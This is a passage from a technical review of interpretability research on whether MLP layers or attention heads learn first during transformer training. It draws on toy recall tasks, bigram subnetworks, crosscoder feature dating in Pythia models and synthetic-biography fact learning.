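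| Step size | The same for all trained weights | Larger for the attention in the first phase |
| Ready first | Scores that classify correctly | Attention that makes correct classification possible |
| Last phase | Attention and linear layer change together | Linear layer changes, attention almost fixed |

The task determines whether the model can give correct answers before its attention changes. In the co-occurrence task it can, and later changes in attention only make the answers more certain. When the first and last letters have to match, the attention must change before any linear layer can classify all the strings. A different initial scale or step size would not change this, although training might take much longer.

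How soon attention can start learning depends on the scale of the initial weights and on whether the query and key matrices are merged. Huang and colleagues can start from zero only because they merge the two matrices, since separate ones would never leave zero. Yang and colleagues use separate matrices with small random initial values, so both causes of delay described earlier apply.

In Huang and colleagues' proof, the attention settles early partly because of the step size. They divide the attention scores by a constant λ, which makes the attention's gradient λ times smaller. In the first phase, they compensate by multiplying its step size by λ. They then drop the multiplier, which slows the attention's learning by a factor of λ and keeps it almost fixed while the linear layer continues to learn. The proof requires λ to be at least of the order of the square of the longest string's length,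 so the slowdown can be large, but their experiment used a λ of only 2. They defend the schedule as an approximation to Adam or to a learning rate that falls during training.

Ordinary text contains both kinds of problem. A model can use an average of the context to make "fish" more likely after "pond", but it has to attend to a particular position to repeat the right one of several names in a passage. Both proofs merge the value weights, and Huang and colleagues do so directly into the linear layer. Neither proof therefore shows how an MLP layer would compare with a head's own value weights on such text.

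## An experiment in which the MLP layer learns first

In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) compare an MLP layer with a head's value weights. They conclude that MLP layers learn simple associations between tokens before attention learns to use the context. This is the most direct claim that MLP layers learn first.

A simple association, as the paper uses the term, depends only on the current token. After "to", for instance, "the" is a good guess. But in "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", the better answer is "Mary", and the model can find it only by combining several earlier tokens. Both kinds of knowledge apply to the same prediction, so researchers can track which one has more influence on it at each point in training.

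### A recall task with a noise token

The task adds noise to the trigger task that Bietti and colleagues used to study induction. There is one trigger, and each sequence again has its own answer, one of 65 characters. But the answer now follows the trigger only with probability 0.5. Otherwise a noise token follows, the same one in every sequence.

If the trigger is "q", the answer is "m" and the noise token is "#", the sequence contains "q m" in some places and "q #" in others. It always ends with "q", and the loss covers only the next token. The best prediction is 50% "m" and 50% "#". A model can learn to predict "#" from the trigger alone, but it needs an induction circuit to predict "m".

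The model has two layers, each with one attention head and an ordinary MLP layer. Chen and colleagues fixed the embeddings and the output matrix at random values and trained everything else with plain gradient descent on batches of 512 sequences.

Within about five steps, the model put nearly all its probability on the noise token. The induction circuit developed later and more slowly. By the end of training, the model predicted the noise token about half the time, as it should.

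Two further measurements connect this order to particular components. When Chen and colleagues removed the second MLP layer from the trained model, the model gave the correct answer with a probability of about 0.98. That layer therefore held almost everything the model had learned about the noise token, and the remaining components could perform induction without it. This result only locates the association at the end of training, so to find out when it formed, they fed the trigger's embedding straight into the second MLP layer and compared the noise token's score in the output with the highest score of any other token. The noise token's score became the highest in the first training steps. The early learning in this model therefore took place in an MLP layer, which the predictions of the whole model couldn't have shown.

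The association doesn't always end up in the second MLP layer. In a variant where that layer was a single linear matrix, removing either MLP layer improved the answers, and removing the first helped more. In the original model, removing the first MLP layer made the answers worse, and the model predicted mostly noise.

The order also depends on when the noise token enters the data. In another run, Chen and colleagues first trained the model without noise, so that it developed an induction head, and then added the noise token. The model again learned to predict noise within about five steps, but this time the attention head had formed first, because the first phase contained no noise association for an MLP layer to learn.

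### Why the MLP layer gets a stronger first update

To explain the order, Chen and colleagues analyse a simpler model with one attention head and one linear MLP layer, whose outputs are added together. Each position's vector already identifies the preceding token, so the model doesn't need a previous-token head. All trained matrices start at zero, vectors for different tokens are at right angles, and ordinary characters are equally common.

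Before training, this model gives each of the 66 tokens a probability of 1/66. The noise token is the right answer half the time, so on average its probability is too low by about 0.48. The other tokens' probabilities are slightly too high. The first update multiplies these errors by the input that each matrix receives:

- **MLP layer.** Its input is the trigger's vector in every example, because every sequence ends with the trigger. The whole signal goes into one link, from the trigger to the noise token. On a new sequence the layer reads the trigger again and returns the full strength of that link.
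- **Value matrix.** Its input is the average of the context, because the head still spreads its attention evenly. Each of the 65 characters makes up about 1/65 of that average, so the update creates 65 weak links to the noise token. On a new sequence the head reads another average and returns the average strength of these links.

Theorem 1 states the result as a margin, which is the noise token's score minus the highest score of any other token. If N is the number of ordinary characters, α the probability of noise after a trigger, and η_f and η_v the learning rates of the MLP layer and the value matrix, the margins after one step are approximately

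η_f α for the MLP layer, and η_v α̂/N for attention,

where α̂ = α²q̂ + α(1 − q̂) and q̂ is the share of noise tokens in the context. That share is typically below 1% here, so α̂ is almost equal to α. With N = 65, α = 0.5 and both learning rates at 1, the margin is about 0.5 from the MLP layer and 0.008 from attention. The query-key weights contribute nothing, because their first gradient is zero.

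Neither margin is large enough yet for a good prediction. The MLP layer's margin raises the probability of the noise token from 1.5% to about 2.5%, while the attention's margin barely changes it. For a probability of 50%, the margin would have to reach about ln 65, or 4.2, which takes more steps.

The 65-fold difference is specific to this task and isn't an estimate for language models. It depends on every sequence ending with the same trigger. With five equally common triggers, each link would get only a fifth of the examples, and by the same calculation the MLP layer's margin would be about 0.1.

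### Random error in the updates

A learning rate 65 times higher for the value matrix would make the two margins equal, but it would also magnify the random error in the update that comes from estimating the gradient on a limited number of sequences. Chen and colleagues call this error gradient noise (unrelated to the noise token) and identify it as a key reason why the MLP layer learns the association first.

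Theorem 1 bounds the random error in each margin for m sequences of T tokens. The table shows these bounds for learning rates of 1, with L = ln(2(N + 1)/δ), where δ is the probability that a bound fails. The last two columns use N = 65, T = 256, α = 0.5, δ = 5% and the experiment's batch size, m = 512. Their values are only illustrative because the theorem doesn't give the bounds' constant factors, which are set to 1 here.

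| | Margin | Limit on the error, up to a constant | Margin in the example | Error in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer | α | √(L/m) | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Attention | α/N | √((1/(TN) + 1/N²)L/m) + L/m | 0.008 | 0.017 |

The MLP layer's signal is about four times the possible error, but the attention signal is less than half that error. With the same constants, the margin exceeds the error once there are about 32 sequences for the MLP layer and about 1,250 for attention. In general, the number of sequences needed grows only with the logarithm of N for the MLP layer, but roughly in proportion to N for attention.

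This part of the argument may carry over to language models better than one based only on gradient size, because Adam's rescaling makes up for small gradients but not for random error. But language models train on large batches with a prediction at every position, and Adam averages gradients over recent steps, so their updates may contain less of this error. The theorem covers a single step of plain gradient descent and doesn't show how these effects balance.

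A separate experiment supports the idea that MLP layers are well suited to simple associations. Chen and colleagues varied how a fixed number of parameters was split between MLP layers and attention, and trained each model for 100 steps at the best learning rate they found for it. Models with more MLP parameters predicted the ordinary character bigrams better.

### How the head learns to avoid the noise token

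In the trained two-layer model, the second-layer head attends to the places where the answer follows a trigger and avoids those where the noise token does. Without noise in the training data, it attends to every token that follows a trigger. Theorem 2 explains the difference in three stages:

1. The MLP layer learns the noise token. From then on, the model gives that token the right probability in every sequence.
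2. Nothing in the context indicates whether noise will come next, so there is no error left for the context to correct on the noise token. The remaining error concerns the answer, and the value matrix learns to copy ordinary characters.
3. The query-key weights start to favour positions that are useful to copy. The answer often stands directly after a trigger, so these positions gain attention. Where the noise token stands there instead, copying it does nothing for the prediction of the answer, and the position gains less.

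The MLP layer thus affects what the head learns. Because the MLP layer already predicts the noise token, the head does not need to copy it.

The theorem describes only the direction of the first change in attention. After one step, the score for the answer's position exceeds the score for a noise position by an amount of order 1/N⁴, which is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for 65 characters, ignoring constants. That difference would be too small to visibly change the attention pattern. The proof also requires unlimited data and a noise probability of at most about 0.38, while the experiment used 0.5.

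Theorem 2 assumes that the MLP layer has already learned the noise token and shows what attention does next, so it isn't additional evidence that the MLP layer learns first. Chen and colleagues also give a rougher argument for the earlier steps, but it depends on the noise token being rarer in the context than other tokens. They note that the head would learn the opposite preference if the noise token were more common.

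### The same order in Pythia's predictions

Chen and colleagues looked for the same order in Pythia 1B. They wrote 100 sentences like the one about Mary and John, with random names, and followed the probabilities of "the", the correct name and the other name through training:

| Step | Tokens | Change |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 | 0.02 billion | The model starts to predict "the" |
| 500 | 1.0 billion | The correct name starts to rise |
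| 2,000 | 4.2 billion | The model begins to prefer the correct name to "the" and to the other name |

Until about step 1,000, the model gave the two names nearly the same probability, so it had not begun to solve the task. It began to improve at about the time induction heads appear in Pythia models. With "Madrid is located in", the model likewise learned to predict "the" first and "Spain" later.

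To test whether MLP layers made the model predict "the", Chen and colleagues simplified some of their weights with LASER. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple matrices, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction with its own strength. LASER keeps the strongest few and deletes the rest. For the name task, they kept 16 of the 2,048 parts (0.8%) in the input matrix of the 11th of 16 MLP layers. For the Madrid sentence, they kept 25 in the last layer.

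At step 14,000, this made the correct name 12.3 times as likely as "the", up from 2.3 times. For the Madrid sentence, the ratio of "Spain" to "the" rose from 0.16 to 11.3. Chen and colleagues also list probabilities that fit these ratios, with "the" falling from about 50% to 3% and "Spain" rising from 8% to 30%.

Part of the preference for "the" therefore passed through late MLP layers at that checkpoint. Chen and colleagues searched for the best layer and amount of truncation for each task, so the ratios show how much truncation can help, not the effect of truncating an arbitrary layer. The deleted weights also have other uses. On a benchmark of school mathematics problems, truncating one MLP layer in each of three other language models improved accuracy when the prompt contained one or two worked examples but reduced it with four or eight. Accuracy for Microsoft's Phi-3 rose from 56.0%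 to 66.1% with one example but fell from 82.7% to 82.3% with eight.

### Why "bigrams first" doesn't mean "MLP layers first"

The Pythia timeline shows that the model learned a simple prediction before it learned to use the context, but it doesn't show which component made that prediction.

The model may not have learned a bigram by step 10. "The" is the most common word in English, so a model that has learned only how common each token is would predict it everywhere. Chen and colleagues tested 30 prepositions and 40 sentences ending in prepositions, and "the" became a top prediction around step 10 in three Pythia models. But they describe no comparison with other endings, such as "the" itself or an adjective. If "the" rose equally after those, the model had learned word frequencies but not yet the bigram "to the". To learn word frequencies, it only has to add the same vector at every position,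 whatever the current token is.

If the association was a bigram, the direct path from the embedding to the prediction could have stored it. Chen and colleagues closed this route in the recall task by fixing the embeddings and the output matrix. In Theorem 1, the MLP layer is a single matrix that turns the current token's vector into a prediction. A trainable output matrix on the direct path would do the same. Its first update would also be the error times the trigger's vector, and at the same learning rate it would also produce a margin of about 0.5. The theorem therefore explains why a component that reads only the current token learns the association faster than one that reads an average of the context, but it doesn't show that an MLP layer would learn it faster than the direct path.

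Hoogland and colleagues found that attention-only models also learn bigrams first, so the order in the predictions doesn't require MLP layers. In Theorem 1, the value matrix likewise begins to predict the noise token in the first step, before the query-key weights have changed. Without an MLP layer, the model would still learn a simple association first, but more slowly and inside the attention layer.

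Chen and colleagues' model without MLP layers supports this. It appears to store the noise association in the value matrices of its first attention layer, together with information it needs to answer correctly. Keeping only the strongest 5% of one of these matrices improved the answers a little, but keeping 1% ruined them. Chen and colleagues also prove, for a single matrix with two possible answers, that training produces a stronger part that tells the answers apart and a weaker part that sets the share of noise. Deleting the weaker part leaves a model whose probability of giving the correct answer approaches 1 as training continues. The proof covers noise probabilities between 0.2 and 0.4.

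The truncation results don't show where Pythia first learned to predict "the" either. They come from step 14,000, long after step 10, and involve late layers. The model could have learned the prediction elsewhere and strengthened it in these layers afterwards.

### Where language models keep their bigrams

In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) looked for the weights sufficient for bigram prediction. They froze a model's weights and trained a mask that keeps some and sets the others to zero. They trained the mask so that the masked model's predictions would match the bigram statistics of web text, with a penalty for each weight kept. The mask did not apply to the embeddings, the output matrix or the normalisation parameters.

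In the fully trained Pythia 1B, a mask that kept 1.4 million of 805 million weights (0.17%) was enough to match a bigram model closely. Chang and Bergen measured the match by surprisal, the loss on a single token. The masked model's surprisal correlated at 0.959 with the bigram model's, compared with 0.632 for the unmasked model. Removing these weights from the unmasked model severely damaged its predictions, whereas removing the same number of random weights from the same matrices had almost no effect.

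The first MLP layer held more of the kept weights than any other layer at every checkpoint. At first sight, this is good evidence that MLP layers learn bigrams. The result was similar in GPT-2 small, which has sequential layers, so it isn't due to Pythia's parallel design, in which the first MLP layer sees only the current token. In the finished Pythia 1B, 82.1% of the kept weights were in MLP layers and the rest in attention. But MLP layers have about two thirds of the weights that the mask covered, so chance alone would put about 67% there. The concentration in the first layer is more striking than the division between MLP layers and attention.

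That concentration can't date the learning, however, because it was already there at step 0, when all the weights were random. Chang and Bergen suggest that larger gradients in early layers may draw the mask towards the first layer. They also tested how much of the result depends on trained embeddings. The table gives the correlation with bigram surprisal for Pythia 1B, where "embeddings" includes the output matrix:

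| Embeddings | Layers | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained, with mask | 0.987 |
| Trained | Random, with mask | 0.986 |
| Random | Random, with mask | 0.896 |
| Trained | None | 0.628 |
| Trained | Replaced by one fitted linear map | 0.936 |

With trained embeddings, a mask over random layers did as well as a mask over trained ones, so this method can find bigrams in the first MLP layer even if that layer has learned nothing. Much of the information is in the embeddings and the output matrix, which Chen and colleagues prevented from learning. But the embeddings weren't enough by themselves, since the correlation without any layers was only 0.628. Something has to turn the current token's vector into one that points towards the next token, and in trained models the first layer does much of this.

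The masks in this table had no penalty for keeping weights and kept roughly half of them, so choosing among random weights amounts to a form of training. Chang and Bergen acknowledge that their method might be too powerful a test. Their better evidence is that removing the small set of weights damages the model, but they tested this only in fully trained models. Nobody has removed the first MLP layer's bigram weights at step 10 or step 100. Doing so would show whether Pythia already depended on them that early.

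The masks do show how long bigram learning lasts. The complete Pythia 1B came closest to pure bigram predictions early in training, then moved away from them as it learned to use more context. The subnetwork matched bigram predictions best more than 2,000 steps later, at about step 4,000, or 8.4 billion tokens. At that checkpoint, 500,000 weights reached a correlation of 0.949, compared with 0.919 for the same number at the end of training. By then the subnetwork had spread to more layers and included more attention weights. Chang and Bergen suggest that the peak could mark when the model has fully learned bigrams. By that measure, Pythia 1B finished learning bigrams after its first induction heads formed, which had happened by 2.1 billion tokens, even though it began to predict like a bigram model long before it could perform induction.

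## When interpretable features appear in Pythia models

Chang and Bergen's masks couldn't show when Pythia's MLP layers began to learn bigrams. Researchers can instead use feature dictionaries to look for properties that the model represents at each checkpoint. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on Pythia 160M and Pythia 6.9B and found that most learned features begin to form around step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens. Induction heads appear in Pythia models at about the same time. However, the crosscoders read the residual stream, so these dates don't show which component produced the features.

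### One dictionary for 32 checkpoints

Ge and colleagues used 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, including all 20 from before step 10,000. Their main dictionaries had 98,304 features for layer 6 of Pythia 160M and 32,768 for layer 16 of Pythia 6.9B. Both layers are near the middle of their models.

Ge and colleagues dated each feature by the length of its output vector at each checkpoint. The crosscoder's training loss includes a penalty that grows with zᵢ‖wᵢ,c‖, where zᵢ is the strength of feature i on a given token and wᵢ,c is its output vector for checkpoint c. If the model lacks the feature at that checkpoint, a long vector adds to the penalty and makes the reconstructed activations less accurate, so training shrinks it almost to zero. To check this measure, they trained linear classifiers to detect from each checkpoint's activations when a feature was active. The classifiers made smaller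 errors where the vector was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87.

Most features in a random sample followed one of two patterns. Some existed in the untrained model, weakened suddenly and recovered around step 128, then gradually faded. The others began to grow around step 1,000 and peaked at different times. Some of these grew abruptly and others slowly, and most lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints.

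Features can exist before training because every token starts with its own random embedding, which already distinguishes it from other tokens. Most features in the first two layers of Pythia 160M were of this kind. A feature that responds to a single token is therefore weak evidence that any component has learned something.

The checkpoints nearest to step 1,000 are at steps 512 and 2,000, so the other features could have begun to form anywhere between about 1.1 and 4.2 billion tokens. Ge and colleagues saw the same two patterns in two other training runs of Pythia 160M and in a GPT-2 model.

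### From single tokens to broader categories

Simple features tend to peak before complex ones, but the relationship is weak. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 learned features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (varied contexts with a common theme). The correlation between a feature's rating and the step at which it peaked was 0.31, so the ratings account for about a tenth of the variation in timing. Complex features may also start to form as early as simple ones but take longer to peak.

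Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, looked at features that affect a particular skill, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. They trained crosscoders on the middle layer of Pythia 1B at different stages of training. Its accuracy on this task rose from about 50% (chance) at 128 million tokens to over 90% at 4 billion. For each feature, they estimated how much setting it to zero would lower the probability of the correct verb relative to the wrong one. They then divided the size of this effect at each checkpoint by the total for all three checkpoints in the crosscoder:

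| Feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Detectors for particular tokens became less important as detectors for whole grammatical categories became more important. This shift continued after accuracy had levelled off, and OLMo 1B showed a similar trend over a longer period. Bayazit and colleagues labelled the most important features by hand and note that early features are harder to interpret, so part of the trend could come from what people can recognise.

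A model can recognise "students" as a plural noun for people from that token alone, without using an attention head, so a more abstract feature doesn't necessarily depend on context. The shift from tokens to categories therefore doesn't show whether heads or MLP layers developed first.

Ge and colleagues identified two kinds of feature in Pythia 6.9B that require the attention mechanism. Previous-token features respond to a particular preceding token, whatever the current token is. They appeared at around steps 1,000 to 5,000 (2.1 to 10 billion tokens). Induction features are active at the second A in the sequence A B … A B but not at the first, and they appeared mostly at steps 10,000 to 100,000 (21 to 210 billion tokens).

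These induction features appear much later than the induction heads that Yin and Steinhardt found at about step 1,000. One possible reason is that a crosscoder can split a lasting function into several features. In Pythia 160M, Ge and colleagues found three features that respond to long passages with repeated text, each present during a different part of training. At every checkpoint after step 2,000, the model had almost exactly one such feature, but larger dictionaries divided the training run among more features. Dating the function by one of the later features would therefore place it much too late. Ge and colleagues didn't test whether such splitting explains the late dates in Pythia 6.9B.

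### About fifty persistent features

Another way to follow features is to train a separate sparse autoencoder at each checkpoint and match features between checkpoints. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, did this for four layers in each of two models, Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M, at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. They matched features from successive checkpoints if their activation strengths on the same text had a correlation of at least 0.5. A feature counted as persistent if it was stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0.

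By this definition, Pythia 160M had 51 persistent features, of which 37 (73%) were present by step 1,000. Pythia 410M had 49, of which 29 (59%) were present by the same step. About a third of the persistent features were already weakly active in the untrained model.

The checkpoints are far apart, so a feature absent at step 1,000 but present at step 10,000 could have formed at any point between 2.1 and 21 billion tokens. That range covers the whole period in which Ge and colleagues saw previous-token features arise. The definition also favours early features, because a feature that first appears after step 40,000 can't be present at four of the six checkpoints. Stecher and colleagues report that stricter definitions raise the share present by step 1,000, up to 100% for features found at all six checkpoints. This isn't additional evidence, because a feature found at all six has to be present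 at step 1,000.

To test how much the finished models depend on these features, Stecher and colleagues removed all of them at once from the four layers. They compared the damage with that from two other groups of about the same size. Features in the first group were active on most of the tokens that activated many narrower features, as the persistent ones were, but were less persistent. Those in the second group had no such narrower features. The table gives the increase in loss, in nats, beyond the loss from replacing the activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions:

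| Features removed | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Less persistent, with many narrower features | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| No narrower features | −0.01 | 0.24 |

A loss increase of 0.90 nats reduces the probability of the correct token to about 41% of its previous value, on geometric average, and an increase of 0.52 nats reduces it to about 59%. The evidence that persistence itself matters is stronger in Pythia 410M than in Pythia 160M, where the 95% confidence intervals for the first two rows overlap widely (0.51 to 1.26 and 0.27 to 0.90).

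The most interpretable features contributed almost nothing to the damage in Pythia 160M. When Stecher and colleagues removed only the 32 persistent features with reasonably clear meanings, such as markers at the start of a sentence, the loss rose by just 0.001 nats. Removing the other 19, many of which respond to broken characters or fragments of text, raised it by 0.91 nats, although the confidence interval is very wide (0.06 to 2.55). The 0.90-nat increase is therefore not evidence that the model depends on interpretable concepts that formed early.

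### What a feature responds to, and its direction

Stecher and colleagues also found that the tokens that activate a persistent feature settle before its direction does. By step 1,000, the features were already active on much the same tokens as at the end of training, but their output vectors pointed in directions almost unrelated to their final ones. Replacing the features' directions in the final model with those from step 1,000 raised the loss by 0.96 nats in Pythia 160M and 0.61 in Pythia 410M, slightly more than removing the features entirely.

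This result follows partly from the method. Stecher and colleagues matched features by what they respond to, so a feature whose responses changed too much could not count as persistent. They set no limit on how much a feature's direction could change. The result shows that a feature can keep its function while its direction changes a great deal, but not that function usually settles before direction.

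Ge and colleagues also found that, in their crosscoders, most features' directions before step 1,000 were nearly at right angles to their directions after it. The features then rotated more slowly and kept some similarity to their early directions until the end of training. This kind of drift makes similarity measures give too late a date for when a component formed.

### What the model learns before step 1,000

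Ge and colleagues divide training into a statistical phase and a feature-learning phase. In the statistical phase, the model's predictions quickly approached the frequencies of single tokens and bigrams, and the loss came close to the lowest value possible with these statistics alone. Few new features had appeared by then.

Their other evidence concerns how much room the features have. For feature i, they calculated

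Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where wᵢ is the feature's output vector at one checkpoint and ŵᵢ is the same vector scaled to length one. A feature at right angles to all the others has a value of 1, while two features of equal length on the same line have a value of ½ each. The sum over all features estimates how many dimensions they effectively use. It fell at first, then rose around the turning point and eventually reached about 70% of the available dimensions in Pythia 160M. Ge and colleagues suggest that the features from the untrained model are squeezed together to make room for new ones. The total also depends on the dictionary, and it was a smaller share in Pythia 6.9B, where the dictionary was small for the size of the model.

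However, the model can represent more than bigrams before step 1,000. He, Shen and colleagues (*Learning to Read Out*, 2026) trained a linear classifier to tell whether the subject of a prompt such as "The keys to the cabinet" is singular or plural. The classifier read the residual stream at the last token, just before the model makes its prediction. In Pythia 6.9B, the classifier was almost always right by step 512, while the model itself still did no better than chance at choosing between the singular and plural verb.

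Some attention head must have carried the information from "keys" to "cabinet". Evenly spread attention might be enough for this, so the result doesn't show that a specialised head had formed. It fits the calculations in which heads learn what to copy before they learn where to attend.

### The output matrix changes at the same time

He and colleagues attribute the delay to the output matrix, or unembedding, which has one row per token. How well a token's row matches the residual stream determines the token's score. Early in training these rows are still changing, so the residual stream can contain an answer that the model doesn't yet output.

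To follow these changes, He and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the rows of the output matrix instead of on activations. In Pythia 160M, 1B and 6.9B, the matrix changed most between steps 512 and about 1,600 (1.1 to 3.4 billion tokens). By step 1,000 in Pythia 160M, linear classifiers could recognise all 35 of the broad word categories tested, such as nouns for animals, from the rows alone.

An early residual stream can sometimes give a lower loss with an output matrix from later in training than with the matrix from the same step. When He and colleagues combined Pythia 1B's residual stream from step 256 with its output matrix from step 1,000, the loss on Wikipedia text was 1.50 nats lower than with the step 256 matrix. For the residual stream from step 512, the loss fell by 0.15 nats. A later matrix still did better than the earlier one after they rotated it to match the earlier one as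 closely as possible.

The evidence is weaker for subject-verb agreement. Applying the final output matrix to the step-1,000 residual stream raised accuracy from 80% to 92.5%, but applying the rotated version of that matrix lowered it to 56.6%. The improvement therefore depended on the final matrix's orientation, so it is poor evidence that the model already represented the answer in its final form.

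He and colleagues also varied the output matrix's learning rate in models with 31 million parameters. The median feature of the matrix peaked at step 128 with a quarter of the usual rate, step 64 with the usual rate, and step 32 with four times the usual rate. At higher rates, information also appeared in the models' predictions sooner after it became available in the residual stream. The models' final losses differed by no more than 0.06 nats. These were single runs of very small models, but they show that the timing of a model's predictions can depend on a component that is neither a head nor an MLP layer.

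Ablation can also date a component's formation too late. If the output matrix can't yet use what a head or an MLP layer writes, removing that component may do little damage. The size of the error can differ between components.

### Timing across training runs

The changes around step 1,000 recur across training runs. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained nine more models at each of five Pythia sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with different starting weights and data order, making ten runs per size with the originals. They then trained classifiers on the models' activations to detect seven kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech and named entities. The classifiers began to improve around step 1,000 and neared their final performance by about step 10,000. Accuracy on other language tasks also followed similar curves across runs, except for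 two of the 410-million-parameter models, which had sudden increases in loss and finished with much lower accuracy.

The weights varied more between runs in the larger models. Van der Wal and colleagues used statistics such as the average size and variance of the weights to divide each run into stages. The first transition came at step 2,000 in every run with 160 million parameters. In runs with 410 million parameters, it came at step 18,000 on average, with a standard deviation of more than 20,000 steps, even excluding the two unusual runs.

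All these runs used the same batch size and learning-rate schedule. Pythia's learning rate rises until step 1,430, which is within the window when the output matrix changes most. We therefore can't tell from comparing seeds how much of their common timing comes from the schedule. We also can't determine the order of the changes around step 1,000, because the checkpoints there are too far apart.

### Which component writes a feature

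The main obstacle to comparing these features with attention heads is that the crosscoder receives only a total. After layer l this is

h_l = x + Σₖ (Attnₖ + MLPₖ),

where x is the embedding and the sum runs over all layers up to l. Layer 6 of Pythia 160M is the seventh layer, since numbering starts at 0. Its output is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of 84 heads and seven MLP layers. A feature for plural nouns could come from any of the MLP layers, from heads that attend to the current token, or from the embedding.

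The property a feature represents sometimes narrows down which component produced it. A previous-token feature requires an attention head that brings information from another position, so some head must have begun doing this by the time the feature appears. However, an MLP layer may have turned that information into the feature.

The sum also allows a more direct test. If u is the set of weights that the crosscoder uses to read a feature at one checkpoint, that checkpoint's part of the feature's strength, before the threshold, divides exactly among the components:

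u · h_l = u · x + Σₖ u · Attnₖ + Σₖ u · MLPₖ.

In a hypothetical example, if the embedding contributes 0.2 to a feature, the heads 0.5 and the MLP layers 1.3, then the MLP layers contribute 65% of the 2.0 total. A researcher could repeat this calculation at successive checkpoints to see when the MLP layers begin to write the feature. Ge and colleagues and Stecher and colleagues date features in the whole residual stream, without separating these contributions. Even if the contributions were separated, a large one from an MLP layer wouldn't show that the layer learned independently of the heads, because it may need information from them.

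### How soon attention and MLP outputs settle

Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024), in *Tending Towards Stability*, measured the outputs of attention and MLP layers separately in five Pythia models, without identifying any features. They compared each layer's output at a checkpoint with its output at the end of training, using centred kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA(A, B) = ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ ‖BᵀB‖).

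A and B contain the layer's outputs at the two checkpoints, with one row per token and the average row subtracted. ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two sets of outputs differ only by a rotation or a change of scale. This makes it more suitable than comparing vectors directly when features keep their function but change direction together.

After 20% of training, the MLP outputs in Pythia 2.8B were somewhat closer to their final state than the attention outputs, with average similarities of 0.8 and 0.7. The average was around 0.5 in the models with 70 and 160 million parameters. At every size, earlier layers settled before later ones.

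This difference is small, comes from a single run, and concerns a late stage of training. Twenty percent of the run is about 60 billion tokens, long after the first induction heads form in Pythia models. Many heads change function after that, as the late spread of attention sinks in Pythia 1B showed. If Pythia 2.8B changes in a similar way, its attention outputs could settle later than its MLP outputs even if its first specialised heads formed before any MLP features did.

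## Factual recall in synthetic biographies and in OLMo-7B

Similarity to the final outputs shows when a layer settles, but not what it has learned. Factual recall is a better test of that because attention and MLP layers should contribute different things to it, as in the earlier Eiffel Tower example. To complete "Canada has the capital city of", attention has to combine the subject, "Canada", with the relation, "has the capital city of", while the answer, "Ottawa", has to come from an association stored in the weights.

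Researchers usually locate such associations in MLP layers, but a transformer can store facts without MLP layers. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs a one-layer attention-only model that recalls facts perfectly, with one head for the subject and another for the relation. A correct answer is therefore good evidence that attention is moving information, but weaker evidence that an MLP layer has stored the fact.

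### Biographies of invented people

When a model is trained on ordinary text, it is hard to tell whether it knows a fact or has memorised a sentence. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, avoided this problem by training models on biographies of invented people. Each person has a unique name and six attributes: date of birth, birthplace, university, subject of study, employer and current city. Each biography gives the attributes in random order, each in its own sentence, such as "James Frida Zhu's habitation is in Cairo."

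Each attribute has 25 sentence templates. For each person, the model trains on 20 and is tested on the other five, so it can't answer correctly by repeating a sentence it has seen. The person's name and the type of attribute always come before the answer, and no attribute can be inferred from another.

This design makes it possible to calculate the exact loss of a model that has learned nothing about individuals. If the model assigns equal probability to the 100 possible subjects of study, its loss on that attribute is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. For a city, with 800 possibilities, the loss is 6.7 nats. The average over all six attributes is about 6.8 nats, so a model with a lower average loss must have learned something about particular people.

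The main model had eight layers and 44 million parameters, and the population was 64,000 people. Training ran for 16,000 steps with 128 biographies per step, so each person appeared about 32 times.

### A plateau before the first facts

The models learned in three phases. In the first, very short phase, they learned how the attribute values are distributed, and the loss fell to the level expected of a model that knows nothing about specific people. In the second, the loss plateaued there for a long time, with accuracy near zero. In the third, the models gradually learned which values belong to which person.

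The plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. With 64,000 people, each person appears once every 500 steps on average, and with 128,000, once every 1,000 steps. If the plateau also doubles, it ends after about the same number of appearances per person. Zucchet and colleagues see this as support for a statistical explanation, in which the model has to encounter the same person several times to learn that the attributes go with the name. In a single biography, "Cairo" could just as well go with something else in the text.

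The scaling doesn't show which component causes the delay, since repetition would help both attention and the stored associations. The plateau also appeared in models with up to 400 million parameters and in a recurrent network without attention heads. The plateau therefore isn't specific to attention, although the recurrent network also has to learn to carry information between positions.

### Attention patterns from another point in training

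To test whether attention was responsible for the delay, Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of a more trained one:

1. They trained a reference model and saved it at several steps.
2. They started a new model from the same initial weights.
3. On every training text, they also ran one saved copy of the reference model and used its attention shares Aᵢⱼ in place of the new model's own. The new model learned everything else, including its value and output weights and its MLP layers.

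The method resembles the clamping that Singh and colleagues used on the induction circuit, but the patterns come from a real model instead of an ideal one.

The new model generally learned better with patterns from later in the reference run. Most of the improvement came from patterns that formed during the plateau, when the reference model's loss was hardly changing. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau.

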